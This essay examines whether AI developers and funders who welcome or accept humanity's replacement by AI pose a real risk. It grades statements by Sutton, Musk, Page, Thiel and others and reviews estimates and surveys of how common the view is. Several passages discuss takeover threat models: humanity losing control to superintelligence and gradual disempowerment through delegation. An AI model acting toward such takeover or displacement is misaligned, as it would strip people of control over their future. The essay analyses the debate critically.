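# AI developers who welcome human replacement: real risk or rhetorical charge?

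## What the charge says and what would make it a real risk

Some people who build or fund artificial intelligence (AI) have said that machines may, or should, take humanity's place, and critics of the industry treat those people as a danger. Solnit (2026) makes the accusation bluntly in the title *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. A milder version reached the business press in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that rival executives were attacking a view said to be common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In that view, people should give up some decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI,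 according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

The charge is that a named developer, company or movement welcomes human replacement and is dangerous for that reason. The second part is much harder to establish than the first.

Sceptics have three replies. The first is that hardly anybody holds the view. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, is very alarmed by what AI builders say in private but concedes that welcoming human extinction does not look "popular or common". Globaia, in a guide to the ideologies behind the AI race, notes that many AI researchers have never come across these ideologies.

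Another reply is that profit and competition decide what AI companies do. A chief executive who wants machines to replace humans and one who dreads it will both buy the same chips and train the same models, because a company that holds back loses customers and investors to its competitors. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), makes a similar argument that an organisation ends up bringing powerful AI about faster, whatever goal it began with.

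The remaining reply is that the accusation is a smear. It is easy to make and useful to competitors, and it is nearly impossible to disprove because nobody can prove they don't secretly want something. Mowshowitz reads the November story this way. He calls its framing uncharitable at best and says "top AI executives" is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

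### Successionism, handover and transhumanism

Critics aim the charge at people who want quite different futures, so the words need fixing before anyone can judge it.

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did, even if humans die out. Teslo's example is Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which describes humans as an intermediary step, "A bootloader, if you will". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) Davis suggests that humanity's purpose may be to make its successors.

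Believing that AI should replace humans is a stronger view than believing that it acceptably may. A definition from the news site Vox, which Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, covers only the stronger view: people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong even to align AI with human values, that is, to build it so that its goals match ours. Teslo also overheard the weaker view in San Francisco, from people who would find it acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took over. Headlines tend to blur the difference. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes people who are "actually pretty okay with" that outcome, which is much weaker than hoping for it. The weaker attitude is a different thing to prove, but it could still do harm, because a person who would not much mind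 an outcome has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it.

Handover, which some writers call handoverism, is the view that living humans should entrust the direction of their future to a superintelligent AI. It does not require anyone to die. In an essay Teslo quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity than keep giving it orders. Teslo raises a serious objection, unrelated to extinction, that humans would become comfortable residents of a civilisation they no longer steer.

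It is hard to say where handover starts. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust, though the two usually happen together. People hand off decisions when they let an AI decide on its own, or when the human "in the loop" in practice approves whatever it recommends. They hand off trust when they rely on an AI not to betray them even though it could. Either handoff can be small. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of a codebase, for example, has already handed off some trust. Mowshowitz makes the same point against the November story, since "some decision-making power" could describe ordinary use of a coding assistant as well as government by machines. The handover that matters here involves a large handoff of both decisions and trust. A rough test is whether people could take the decisions back. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed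 AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, sets the same threshold, an AI with ultimate control over the future of the species.

Some arguments that sound like support for handover are conditional, and a person can make them without endorsing it. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing off to AIs that reason carefully about ethics, because AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. The same piece acknowledges that a reader could think any handoff is a mistake and still prefer that it go to AIs of this kind if one is coming anyway.

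Transhumanism aims to use technology to transform humans, even to the point where their bodies or minds are no longer biologically human. Torres reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks humans must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Altman intends to be part of that future himself. As Torres points out, transhumanism would continue the human line in altered form, whereas successionism would have new machines displace it, like an invasive species on an island.

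Torres does not think the contrast should comfort anyone. Once enhanced or digital beings run the world, Torres argues, unenhanced humans will be useless to them and will still use up resources, so the old species will soon die out whether or not anybody planned it. Torres may be right that transhumanists who expect the two kinds to live side by side are fooling themselves. But this argument is about where transhumanism leads, and a critic who makes the charge against Altman has to show separately that he wants ordinary humans gone.

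### Expecting the worst is not wanting it

A person can also believe that AI will probably end humanity and hate the idea. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort expert opinion by what people predict, and their "extinction doctrine" is a forecast: humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose its power for good. Their list of estimates includes one of 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in order to speak freely about the dangers. Hinton also signed the 2023 statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (The same paper has a "replacement doctrine", which is a trap for anyone searching for quotations. It means that AI will take over many human tasks while civilisation carries on much as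 before.)

Writers often confuse predicting that AI will replace humans with wanting it to. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, defines handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give control of its future to AI, but people who expect this may oppose those who want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the force that drives society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his explanation that people share this view because they think displacement is inevitable, and quotes him as saying, "I despise the silent consensus".

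One employee of a large AI company is harder to classify. He told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that it was the only outcome he could foresee and was better than everybody dying. He ranked two bad outcomes without welcoming either, though he still works on the technology he expects to bring one of them about.

Solnit's essay opens with a similar case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. If Coxon is right, those people are risking other people's lives, which may well be worse than holding an odd philosophy. But this is a charge of recklessness, and it would apply even if they all loved humanity.

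### From a belief to a danger

Suppose that somebody really is a successionist. For that to put anyone at risk, five things have to be true together.

1. Someone holds the view.
2. That person has discretion, a range of choices that owners, staff, rivals or the state will not overrule.
3. The view changes a decision. Without it, the same person in the same position would have chosen differently.
4. The changed decision makes human loss likelier. For successionism the loss is extinction; for handover it is control that people cannot get back.
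5. Nobody stops it in time.

A chief executive could sincerely believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir without that belief doing any damage. Suppose the company's safety staff want to hold a new model back for three months, and the chief executive decides to release it. If the board would have fired anyone who agreed to the delay, the chief executive had no discretion. If a rival was about to launch and any chief executive would have done the same, the belief changed nothing. A regulator might also block the release. Or the belief might influence something else, such as a grant for research on whether AI systems can suffer, and it is hard to see how that alone would bring extinction closer.

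A chain like this is less likely to hold than it feels, because the probabilities multiply. If each of the five links has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent a link, the chance is roughly a third. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the chain needs to hold for only one person, and even a 3 per cent chance of losing everyone would be appalling.

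Sceptics who reply that the view is rare are disputing the first link. That reply alone is weaker than it seems, because the positions believers hold matter more than their number. A thousand successionist graduate students may matter less than one successionist with a controlling stake in a frontier company (a company that trains the most capable models). Sceptics have to show that the view is rare among people with the discretion to act on it, a much smaller group that is harder to survey.

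Competition bears on the second and third links. It limits what a leader can do without losing the company, and the most profitable of the remaining options may already be the one a successionist would choose. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* further supports the sceptic by arguing that people who work on a technology they think dangerous feel a tension and look for a story that resolves it. The popular stories are that the good guys should get there first or that the risk isn't so high; successionism is a less common one. On this account, the belief arose to excuse what they were already doing, so removing it wouldn't change their conduct. This seems plausible for many people, but someone who has talked themselves into thinking extinction acceptable has lost one reason to stop later, when stopping might be possible.

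The reply that the charge is a smear is about the accuser, and it bears on the risk only if it casts doubt on the evidence for the first link. The accuser's motives matter a great deal when that evidence comes from unnamed sources describing the mood inside a competitor, but hardly at all when it is a signed essay or a recorded interview that anyone can check.

None of the three replies addresses the last two links. Even if all three fail, a sceptic could still ask whether the decision in question made anything worse, and who could have prevented it.

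### Real, rhetorical or both

The charge can describe a real risk, serve a rhetorical purpose, do both, or do neither, because the first depends on the accused and the second on the accuser. It does both when a company spreads a true story about a competitor to drive away its customers. It does neither when an honest, frightened critic misreads a joke.

In October 2026, Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected the responses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, whose employer competes with Musk's company, pressed two other technologists to say whether they agreed with Musk. Ball had a motive to embarrass a rival, but also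 seems sincere, judging from the Harvard lecture later that month. Ball's and Marcus's reactions, even if sincere, don't establish what Musk believes.

The remedy depends on whether belief or competition drives the companies' conduct. If belief does, it matters who leads an AI company, so directors should ask candidates what they think of human extinction, and investors with voting shares should care about the reply. If competition does, replacing the leader changes little, since the next one inherits the same rivals and bills. An effective remedy would then have to bind all the companies at once. Teslo, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, says that some AI builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

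On the competitive account, humanity could lose control even if there were no successionists. In the scenario Amadori and colleagues describe, organisations delegate more and more to AI systems because the systems work, and those that hesitate fear falling behind, until people have given up control by "gradually handing it over". Other writers call this gradual disempowerment. If that is the main danger, a campaign could expose every successionist executive and force them out without reducing it much.

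## Reading what developers have said about replacement

The charge that a developer welcomes human replacement usually starts from a few words the developer said. A listener who already distrusts the speaker can take a joke, a shrug or a long silence as a wish for human extinction, so it helps to decide in advance which responses would indicate which attitudes. The scale below ranks attitudes from the one that fits the charge best to the one that fits it worst.

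| Attitude | What a person with this attitude thinks |
|---|---|
| Wants replacement | AI should take humanity's place |
| Would accept it | Human extinction would be all right if the successor were better |
| Would not resist it | Replacement may be bad, but fighting it is pointless or wrong |
| Favours handover | Humans should live on while a superintelligence directs their future |
| Expects loss of control and regrets it | AI will probably take over, and that would be terrible |

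People who want replacement or would accept it are successionists. Someone who wouldn't resist it is a borderline case, because not resisting an outcome is different from being happy with it. The table includes handover only because critics make the same charge against it.

The table covers the displacement of humans, so the transhumanist hope of transforming humans into something else needs a separate category. A prediction gets no grade if the speaker gives no sign of whether they would welcome the outcome.

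Five questions are worth asking before grading anything:

1. Are these the speaker's own words, or another person's memory of them?
2. What was the question, and what did the speaker say next?
3. When did the speaker say it?
4. Has the speaker corrected it since?
5. Might the speaker have been provoking people, or selling something?

An old quotation may contradict what a developer now believes. In 1996, aged 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky declared that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life", as Ginevra Davis recounts in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. He changed his mind about a decade later, and is now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

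Corrections also deserve some suspicion, because they may be damage control. The best test is whether the speaker was already saying the same thing before the controversy. Marketing is the hardest of the five to rule out, because an entrepreneur who warns that a machine will surpass humans is also advertising the machine.

### Sutton's conditional yes

Richard Sutton is probably the critics' strongest witness. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, he has spoken on the record several times, and he builds AI. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The entry *Richard S. Sutton* on Kris Yotam's wiki says he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind's Alberta office from 2017 to 2023 and joined the company Keen Technologies in 2024, while remaining a professor at the University of Alberta. In *Rich Sutton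 and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the two researchers say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. But Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at any big technology company.

Critics mostly quote what Sutton told David Price for an October 2025 Wall Street Journal article about people Price called "cheerful apocalyptics". Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. He said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

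That is about as clear a case of accepting a better successor as anyone will find. The "if" counts in his favour, because he didn't say that humans are in fact holding anything back. But it counts against him that Price had asked about AIs deciding to get rid of everybody, not about humans dwindling peacefully over ten thousand years.

Elsewhere Sutton is warmer about AI and less alarming about people. Rifat writes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 conference that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Autonomy falls well short of rule, since most adults are autonomous and very few govern anyone. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that one can view AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", in which case people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".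 According to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to build. He also said they would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, so he presumably doesn't expect them to massacre people.

The most useful evidence is Sutton's September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Sutton said humans should avoid feeling entitled to a good future just because they were here first, which sounds as if he wouldn't resist replacement. But near the end he also said it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which would rule out extermination.

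The two interviews appeared only weeks apart, so Sutton probably hadn't changed his mind. More likely, he took Price's question as a puzzle about whether anything could matter more than humans, or he had never compared the two thoughts. His grade stays the same because he would accept replacement by something better but hasn't asked for it.

### Faggella and Davis

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, goes further. Landymore reports that he thinks the goal of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. Anyone with that goal wants humans to be replaced, though only by something worthy. Faggella also told Price that creatures with opposable thumbs would not be the "eternal locus" of everything that matters morally.

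Faggella, who doesn't run a frontier company, obviously enjoys shocking people, but the line about thumbs is milder than the slogan. A person could agree that humans won't be the most valuable things in existence forever and still want them to be around for the next million years. The grade therefore rests on the "worthy successor" idea. That idea is quoted here from a journalist's summary, so anyone who wants to use it against Faggella should read his own writing first.

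Ginevra Davis, a writer with no known role in building AI, published her essay in March 2026 in Arena, a magazine about American technology and industry. She asks whether building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life, using "meaning" in a sense close to function, as when we say a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it. Davis admits that a function isn't enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined humans learning that aliens had bred them as food, which would give them a cosmic purpose but no comfort. So the superintelligence would have to be good, and worth creating for its own sake.

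Davis then imagines aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find nothing left of human civilisation except an AI, or a swarm of AIs, pursuing its own projects. Humans have "dissolved back into the stardust".

This is a supposition, and later in the Arena essay Davis warns that superintelligence could end "extremely poorly for humanity" and declines to predict what will happen. But Davis also calls the creation of superintelligence "humanity's greatest act of trust, and hope" and ends by toasting the journey to the stars "per hominem", through man. Davis wants the successor built and seems content for humans to have been a stage on the way. This is acceptance of replacement, and it comes close to wanting it. It is unclear whether Davis would still make the toast if humans and AIs could both survive.

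### The reasons they give

Sutton compares AIs to children. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. The comparison is a fair argument against assuming that control is the only proper way to relate to another mind.

Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since Nazis were human and nobody would feel relaxed about handing power to a future generation of them. Patel also noted that parents try to raise honest children who refuse to do harm, and thought this might be a reasonable target for AI. Sutton partly agreed but asked whether there are any universal values to teach. A simpler problem with the comparison is that children don't usually wipe out their parents.

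The remark about DNA belongs to an argument about what minds are made of. In Price's summary, the cheerful apocalyptics hold that silicon and biology are different materials for consciousness and that neither kind of consciousness is worth more. If they're right, a digital mind could matter as much as a human one, but killing eight billion humans would still be about the worst thing anyone could do. The conclusion that "it would be OK" also requires that the successors be much better than humans and unable to exist alongside them, and the remark about DNA supports neither claim.

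The broadest argument is about cosmic evolution. Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now produces designed beings. Until now, he says, people have made intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. That overstates how well developers understand current AI models, since they often can't explain why the models do what they do. Davis adds that carbon compounds can assemble themselves into living things and computer chips can't, so carbon-based life had to come first and evolve a species that could make chips.

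Even if all of this is true, nothing follows about what people ought to do, because coming later doesn't make something better. Landymore also points out a weakness in how the story describes humans. They are expendable, yet they have a vital role in the cosmos as the stepping stone to something greater, and there is no explanation of why the cosmos needs something greater.

Davis answers this with a dilemma. If some things really matter, a vastly better mind should be able to discover them and carry on the work. If nothing matters, humans lose nothing by disappearing. Both halves look weak. A mind might work out what is good and not care, as clever people sometimes do. And a parent whose child dies has lost something, whether or not anything matters objectively. Successionists and everyone else mainly disagree about whether value has to exist independently of people to count, or whether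 it's enough that living people care.

### Page, at second hand

The public knows Larry Page's view only through other people's accounts, which disagree. Page co-founded Google and used to run it. In the book *Life 3.0*, MIT professor Max Tegmark wrote that Page made a passionate case at a party for digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and thought people should let the best minds win. Even the date is uncertain. Landymore puts the conversation in 2015, while Slashdot puts it in 2017, the year the book came out.

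Tegmark also recalled, in passages that The Christian Post quotes, that Page worried "AI paranoia" would delay a "digital utopia" and sometimes called Elon Musk "speciesist" for treating silicon life as inferior.

Musk has told the story differently. In July 2024 he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that Page thought everyone would eventually upload their minds to a computer and become robots, adding "if I'm not misspeaking". Faithwire (2024) reports that Peterson saw little difference between that and the death of humanity. But this version describes humans being transformed, unlike Tegmark's. By December 2026 Musk was giving a harsher account, in which Page had called him a speciesist for insisting that the future must contain humans as well as machine consciousness.

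If Tegmark remembered Page's words correctly, Page wanted digital life to arrive and didn't want anyone to hold it back, but it's unclear from them whether he wanted humans to disappear. Someone can think silicon minds deserve equal treatment without wanting biological ones gone, so the "speciesist" remark proves little by itself. Musk isn't a neutral witness, since he gives this quarrel as a reason for founding OpenAI. This report therefore doesn't give Page a firm grade. Page could easily clear this up, and until he does, anyone who calls him a successionist should say "reportedly".

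### Musk's bootloader

Musk is the only speaker in this group who runs a frontier company today, and his view is the hardest to determine. He has used the same metaphor for over a decade in quite different moods. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was unfortunately looking more probable. In April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears" to be so, without saying whether he minded. Davis, who quotes both posts, read the second as a sign that Musk had given up, though with some awe.

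In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a bootloader, his term for humanity. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his old warning and noted that he was still voicing concerns about safety.

Taken alone, the post looks like at least acceptance of replacement. Gary Marcus's reading, that Musk was ready to replace humans, is understandable, but it isn't the only one possible. A bootloader stops running once it has done its job, but, as Davis points out, the computer doesn't necessarily delete it, so the metaphor leaves open what happens to the humans.

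Two months later Musk discussed the metaphor at length on God Coded, a podcast from Tablet magazine. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) is an edited Chinese translation, so it can be relied on only for the gist of what he said. Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he did not think humans should therefore give way to it. He argued that humans should remain as a last safety backstop, because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are and humans are at least tough and adaptable on Earth. His favourite future was that of Iain Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligent AIs look after humans and help them flourish.

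The clarification was probably not entirely damage control. In May 2024, long before the bootloader post caused trouble, he had already said that biological intelligence could serve "as a backstop", according to Nordot. Not everyone who saw the October post will have heard the clarification. The outlet that had reported the post published its podcast story, *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026), with a headline about humans being gods to Tesla's robots.

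Musk's statements may be provocation or marketing. He owns a rocket company, which would profit from any plan to send superintelligence to the stars. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls him an "unreliable narrator" who often makes false statements on purpose. A critic who dismisses the reassuring December interview for that reason can't then rely on the alarming October post.

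Taken together, Musk's statements do not suggest that he wants replacement. The October post supports acceptance, but the December interview contradicts it. The Culture is closer to handover, because in Banks's novels the AIs run the civilisation and the humans enjoy themselves. Musk may not see it that way, since he also wants humans to act as a safeguard. He hasn't explained how humans would restrain minds millions of times more powerful than their own.

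### Thiel's pause

Peter Thiel's best-known contribution to the subject is his hesitation in June 2025, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, suggested that he would surely prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh" and started a sentence he didn't finish. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel protested that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked directly whether the human race should survive. Thiel said "Yes", then added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems." The Nation (2025), which printed the exchange, reports that he moved on to his hopes that technology would defeat death and deliver the eternal life that Christianity promises.

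The headline of Komando's *Musk wants a chip in your skull* (2026) ends with Thiel being asked whether humans should survive, "and paused". The headline is accurate but leaves out his answer.

Thiel belongs in the separate category for transformation. He may have hesitated because he hopes people will become immortal, as his next remarks suggest, and wondered whether "the human race" would still describe them. That's a guess, and most people would have said yes faster. But the pause is weak evidence compared with what he said before and after it. Thiel is an investor and funder. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* reports that he has funded a good deal of anti-ageing research, which fits the interview, and that he was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which warns about superintelligence.

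### Torres's objection

Torres objects to putting people like Thiel in a separate category. In October 2026 Torres argued that the term "AI successionism" obscures a larger group who also want ordinary humans to go, but want transformed humans to replace them. Torres calls this group the TESCREAL movement, a critics' label for several futurist ideologies including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), and regards it as Silicon Valley's orthodox worldview. In Torres's view, the two camps agree that the biological species should go and disagree only about what should replace it, so a journalist who writes only about successionists makes the others look like defenders of humanity.

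As Torres describes it, the plan is first to create or become a new posthuman species, then to replace humanity with it. People who want only the first step hold the "coexistence view", while those who want both hold the "replacement view".

Torres is right about the gap. If someone said that uploaded minds should inherit the Earth and that everyone who refused to upload should die out, this person would be no better than a successionist to those who refused. Labeling the view "transformation" would make it sound harmless. We can close the gap by also grading people who favor transformation on what they want for humans who would rather stay as they are. The same attitudes apply, such as wanting those humans gone, accepting their disappearance, or declining to resist it.

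Several of Torres's examples don't show that the speaker welcomes human replacement. Sam Altman's claim that people must merge with machines to survive doesn't reveal what he wants for people who don't merge. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out. Torres lists Yudkowsky because he once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", which Torres takes as a hint that there might be ethical reasons to get rid of them. The quote is a fragment of a question, and a reader would need the rest of the conversation to interpret it. Thiel, who wasn't on the list, said yes to human survival, so by his own account he holds the coexistence view.

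The case therefore depends mainly on Torres's argument that coexistence couldn't last. If that argument is correct, people who believe in coexistence are wrong about the future, but it doesn't follow that they want extinction. Torres acknowledges that one can accept the first step without the second. The claim that most of the movement wants posthumans to usurp the species still has to be shown one person at a time. According to Torres, many have said so explicitly, and those people are easy to grade.

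### Forecasts, wishes and borrowed words

The most common misreading is to take a forecast for a wish. Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that Musk told the editor of The Economist in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans would no longer be in charge in ten. A headline writer could easily turn this into "Musk wants machines in charge". Yet in 2014 he made much the same forecast and hoped it was wrong.

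Another mistake is to attribute a view to someone who is only reporting it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was describing what he hears from AI researchers at dinners and parties when he told Price that "clearly what we should do is get out of the way" of AI. These researchers think that anyone who favours people over AI has caught a "reprehensible mind virus". Lanier had called one such idea "crazy" in print. Without this context, the first quotation makes him sound like a successionist.

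People also make the opposite error of treating a wish as a forecast. Price observes that the cheerful apocalyptics sometimes describe humanity's doom in purely factual terms, while their value judgements show through. He finds a distaste for the human body as slow and fragile, and a version of "might makes right". The word "inevitable" can be a sign of this error. Sutton's abstract begins with what is bound to happen and ends with how people should feel about it. A quick test is to cross out the prediction and see whether a value judgement remains. Nothing remains of Musk's ten-year forecast, but Sutton's appeal to courage, pride and a sense of adventure does.

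## Counting how many hold the view and how much power they have

Nobody seems to have properly counted how many of the people who build AI hold the view, and quotations from a handful of well-known people can't show whether it is rare. Journalists and people in the field have given impressions that range from a "niche position" to "a large fraction" of the people who work on AI safety.

### Impressions from inside the field

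David Price called the view a "niche position" in the Wall Street Journal article for which he interviewed Sutton and Faggella. That was a reporter's judgement rather than a count. But he also writes, in the extracts on Slashdot, that Larry Page isn't the only top industry figure untroubled by the thought of AIs pushing humanity aside.

Sigal Samuel seems to contradict him. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she reports on a symposium about building a "worthy successor", which Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The event was invitation-only, and Samuel had to promise to name only the keynote speakers. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, and people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

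Both journalists may be right, since Price was talking about how many people hold the view and Samuel mostly about how well connected they are.

Still, a guest list is weak evidence of what the guests think. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to the symposium and argued that AI should remain a tool. Samuel also went, and she dislikes the idea of a successor. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Even if that was true, a person can reject the claim that AI is just a tool without wanting humans to die out, for instance because they think AIs may one day have feelings. When Samuel joined a couple of dozen attendees for drinks afterwards, she found that some didn't call themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. People also attend such events out of curiosity,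 to argue, or to meet wealthy people.

At the drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." He clearly accepted replacement, and no trick question led him to say so. This shows that at least one person at the big companies holds the view. But even twenty people like him on that balcony would have been a tiny share of the thousands who work at these companies, and they would have been there because the subject appealed to them.

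Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

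If Critch spoke to 300 people, his range of 1 to 10 per cent would mean between three and thirty of them, which is anything from a few people to a sizeable minority. He also defines "successionist" more broadly than usual, as anyone who foresees that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts that. The motives he lists include misanthropy, the belief that AIs are humanity's children, egoism and shortsightedness. He would therefore count an engineer who expects disaster but would rather get rich first, even if that engineer has no opinion about who deserves to inherit the Earth. Critch also has a stake in the answer, because his post recommends businesses that serve humans as a remedy for successionism, and his own health start-up is one of them. He is open about this, and the worry seems to have come first and led him to found the company.

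The bigger problem with the estimate is that one person's conversations are a poor sample. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 developers are successionists, and half of them discuss the fate of humanity with Critch, compared with a tenth of the other 980. Critch would then have 108 such conversations, ten of them with successionists. About 9 per cent of the people he'd talked to would hold the view, compared with 2 per cent of all the developers. Memory probably makes this worse, since a colleague who wants humanity gone is much easier to remember than one who talked about routine work. Friends also pick up ideas from one another, so ten successionists in one social circle are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

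Estimating from a personal network can also undercount the people who hold the view. According to Vox, the people at the symposium know their view is taboo. Some people who share it presumably keep quiet around anyone who might object, and a well-known critic of the view might never meet any of them.

### Handover, and the trouble with yes or no

Support for handover, in which humans survive but give up control, looks much more widespread. Teslo found it "alarmingly common" in San Francisco, even among people who devote their careers to keeping humanity alive. An estimate attributed to her puts it at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community. Unless that figure comes from asking a sample of people the same question, it deserves no more weight than "alarmingly common" does. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks when she published the essay, and the people she had met by then could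 easily all have come through the same few friends. The figure also describes support for handover among people who work on safety, so it is not an estimate of the share of AI developers who want humans gone.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery has the impression that "a large fraction" of the same community endorses AI replacing humanity, provided the AI is advanced and aligned enough, and would prefer this to a future in which our own descendants spread across the planets more slowly. Panickssery doesn't give a count either, and this impression is hard to reconcile with Teslo's remark that successionism doesn't look common.

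The proviso probably accounts for much of the difference. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander shows how much it can matter by telling two stories. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live alongside people for a while, then settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly, while the humans either stay on Earth or die out. In the other, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander can imagine calling the real outcome "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on which story it resembles. He would want the successors to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art and philosophy. Even then, he would resist them if they came by force, just as he would resist a fleet of aliens cleverer than us.

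Whether Alexander counts as a successionist may depend on which question he is asked. He might well say no if asked whether AI should replace humanity, but he'd apparently say yes if asked whether he could ever accept it. Two honest observers could therefore question the same hundred people like him and report opposite results.

### What surveys of researchers have asked

A large survey would avoid the problem of personal networks. For the best-known one, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 of them, roughly one in seven, took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains that, in one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half said 5 per cent or more.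 The average was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. The survey is three years old, so it records what researchers thought before most of the progress that now worries people.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the way the survey framed its questions, and others wondered whether only a few respondents had answered the part about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey assigned questions at random, and that the two types of question that mentioned extinction covered 97 and 95 per cent of respondents.

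These arguments hardly matter to the charge, because the survey measured how likely researchers think extinction is, not whether they would welcome it. A researcher might put the chance at 1 per cent and still be a successionist, because he thinks AI ought to replace us but doubts that it will.

One type of question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be, gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Anyone who thinks extinction would be fine, given a good enough successor, can't express that view in their answer. The question about permanent loss of power has a similar gap. Someone who hopes humanity will deliberately raise a successor and hand over to it may not regard that as a loss, and so would give a lower number.

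The figures behind an online panic in September 2026 were also forecasts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned from Jacob Coxon's resignation post that leading researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes much higher.

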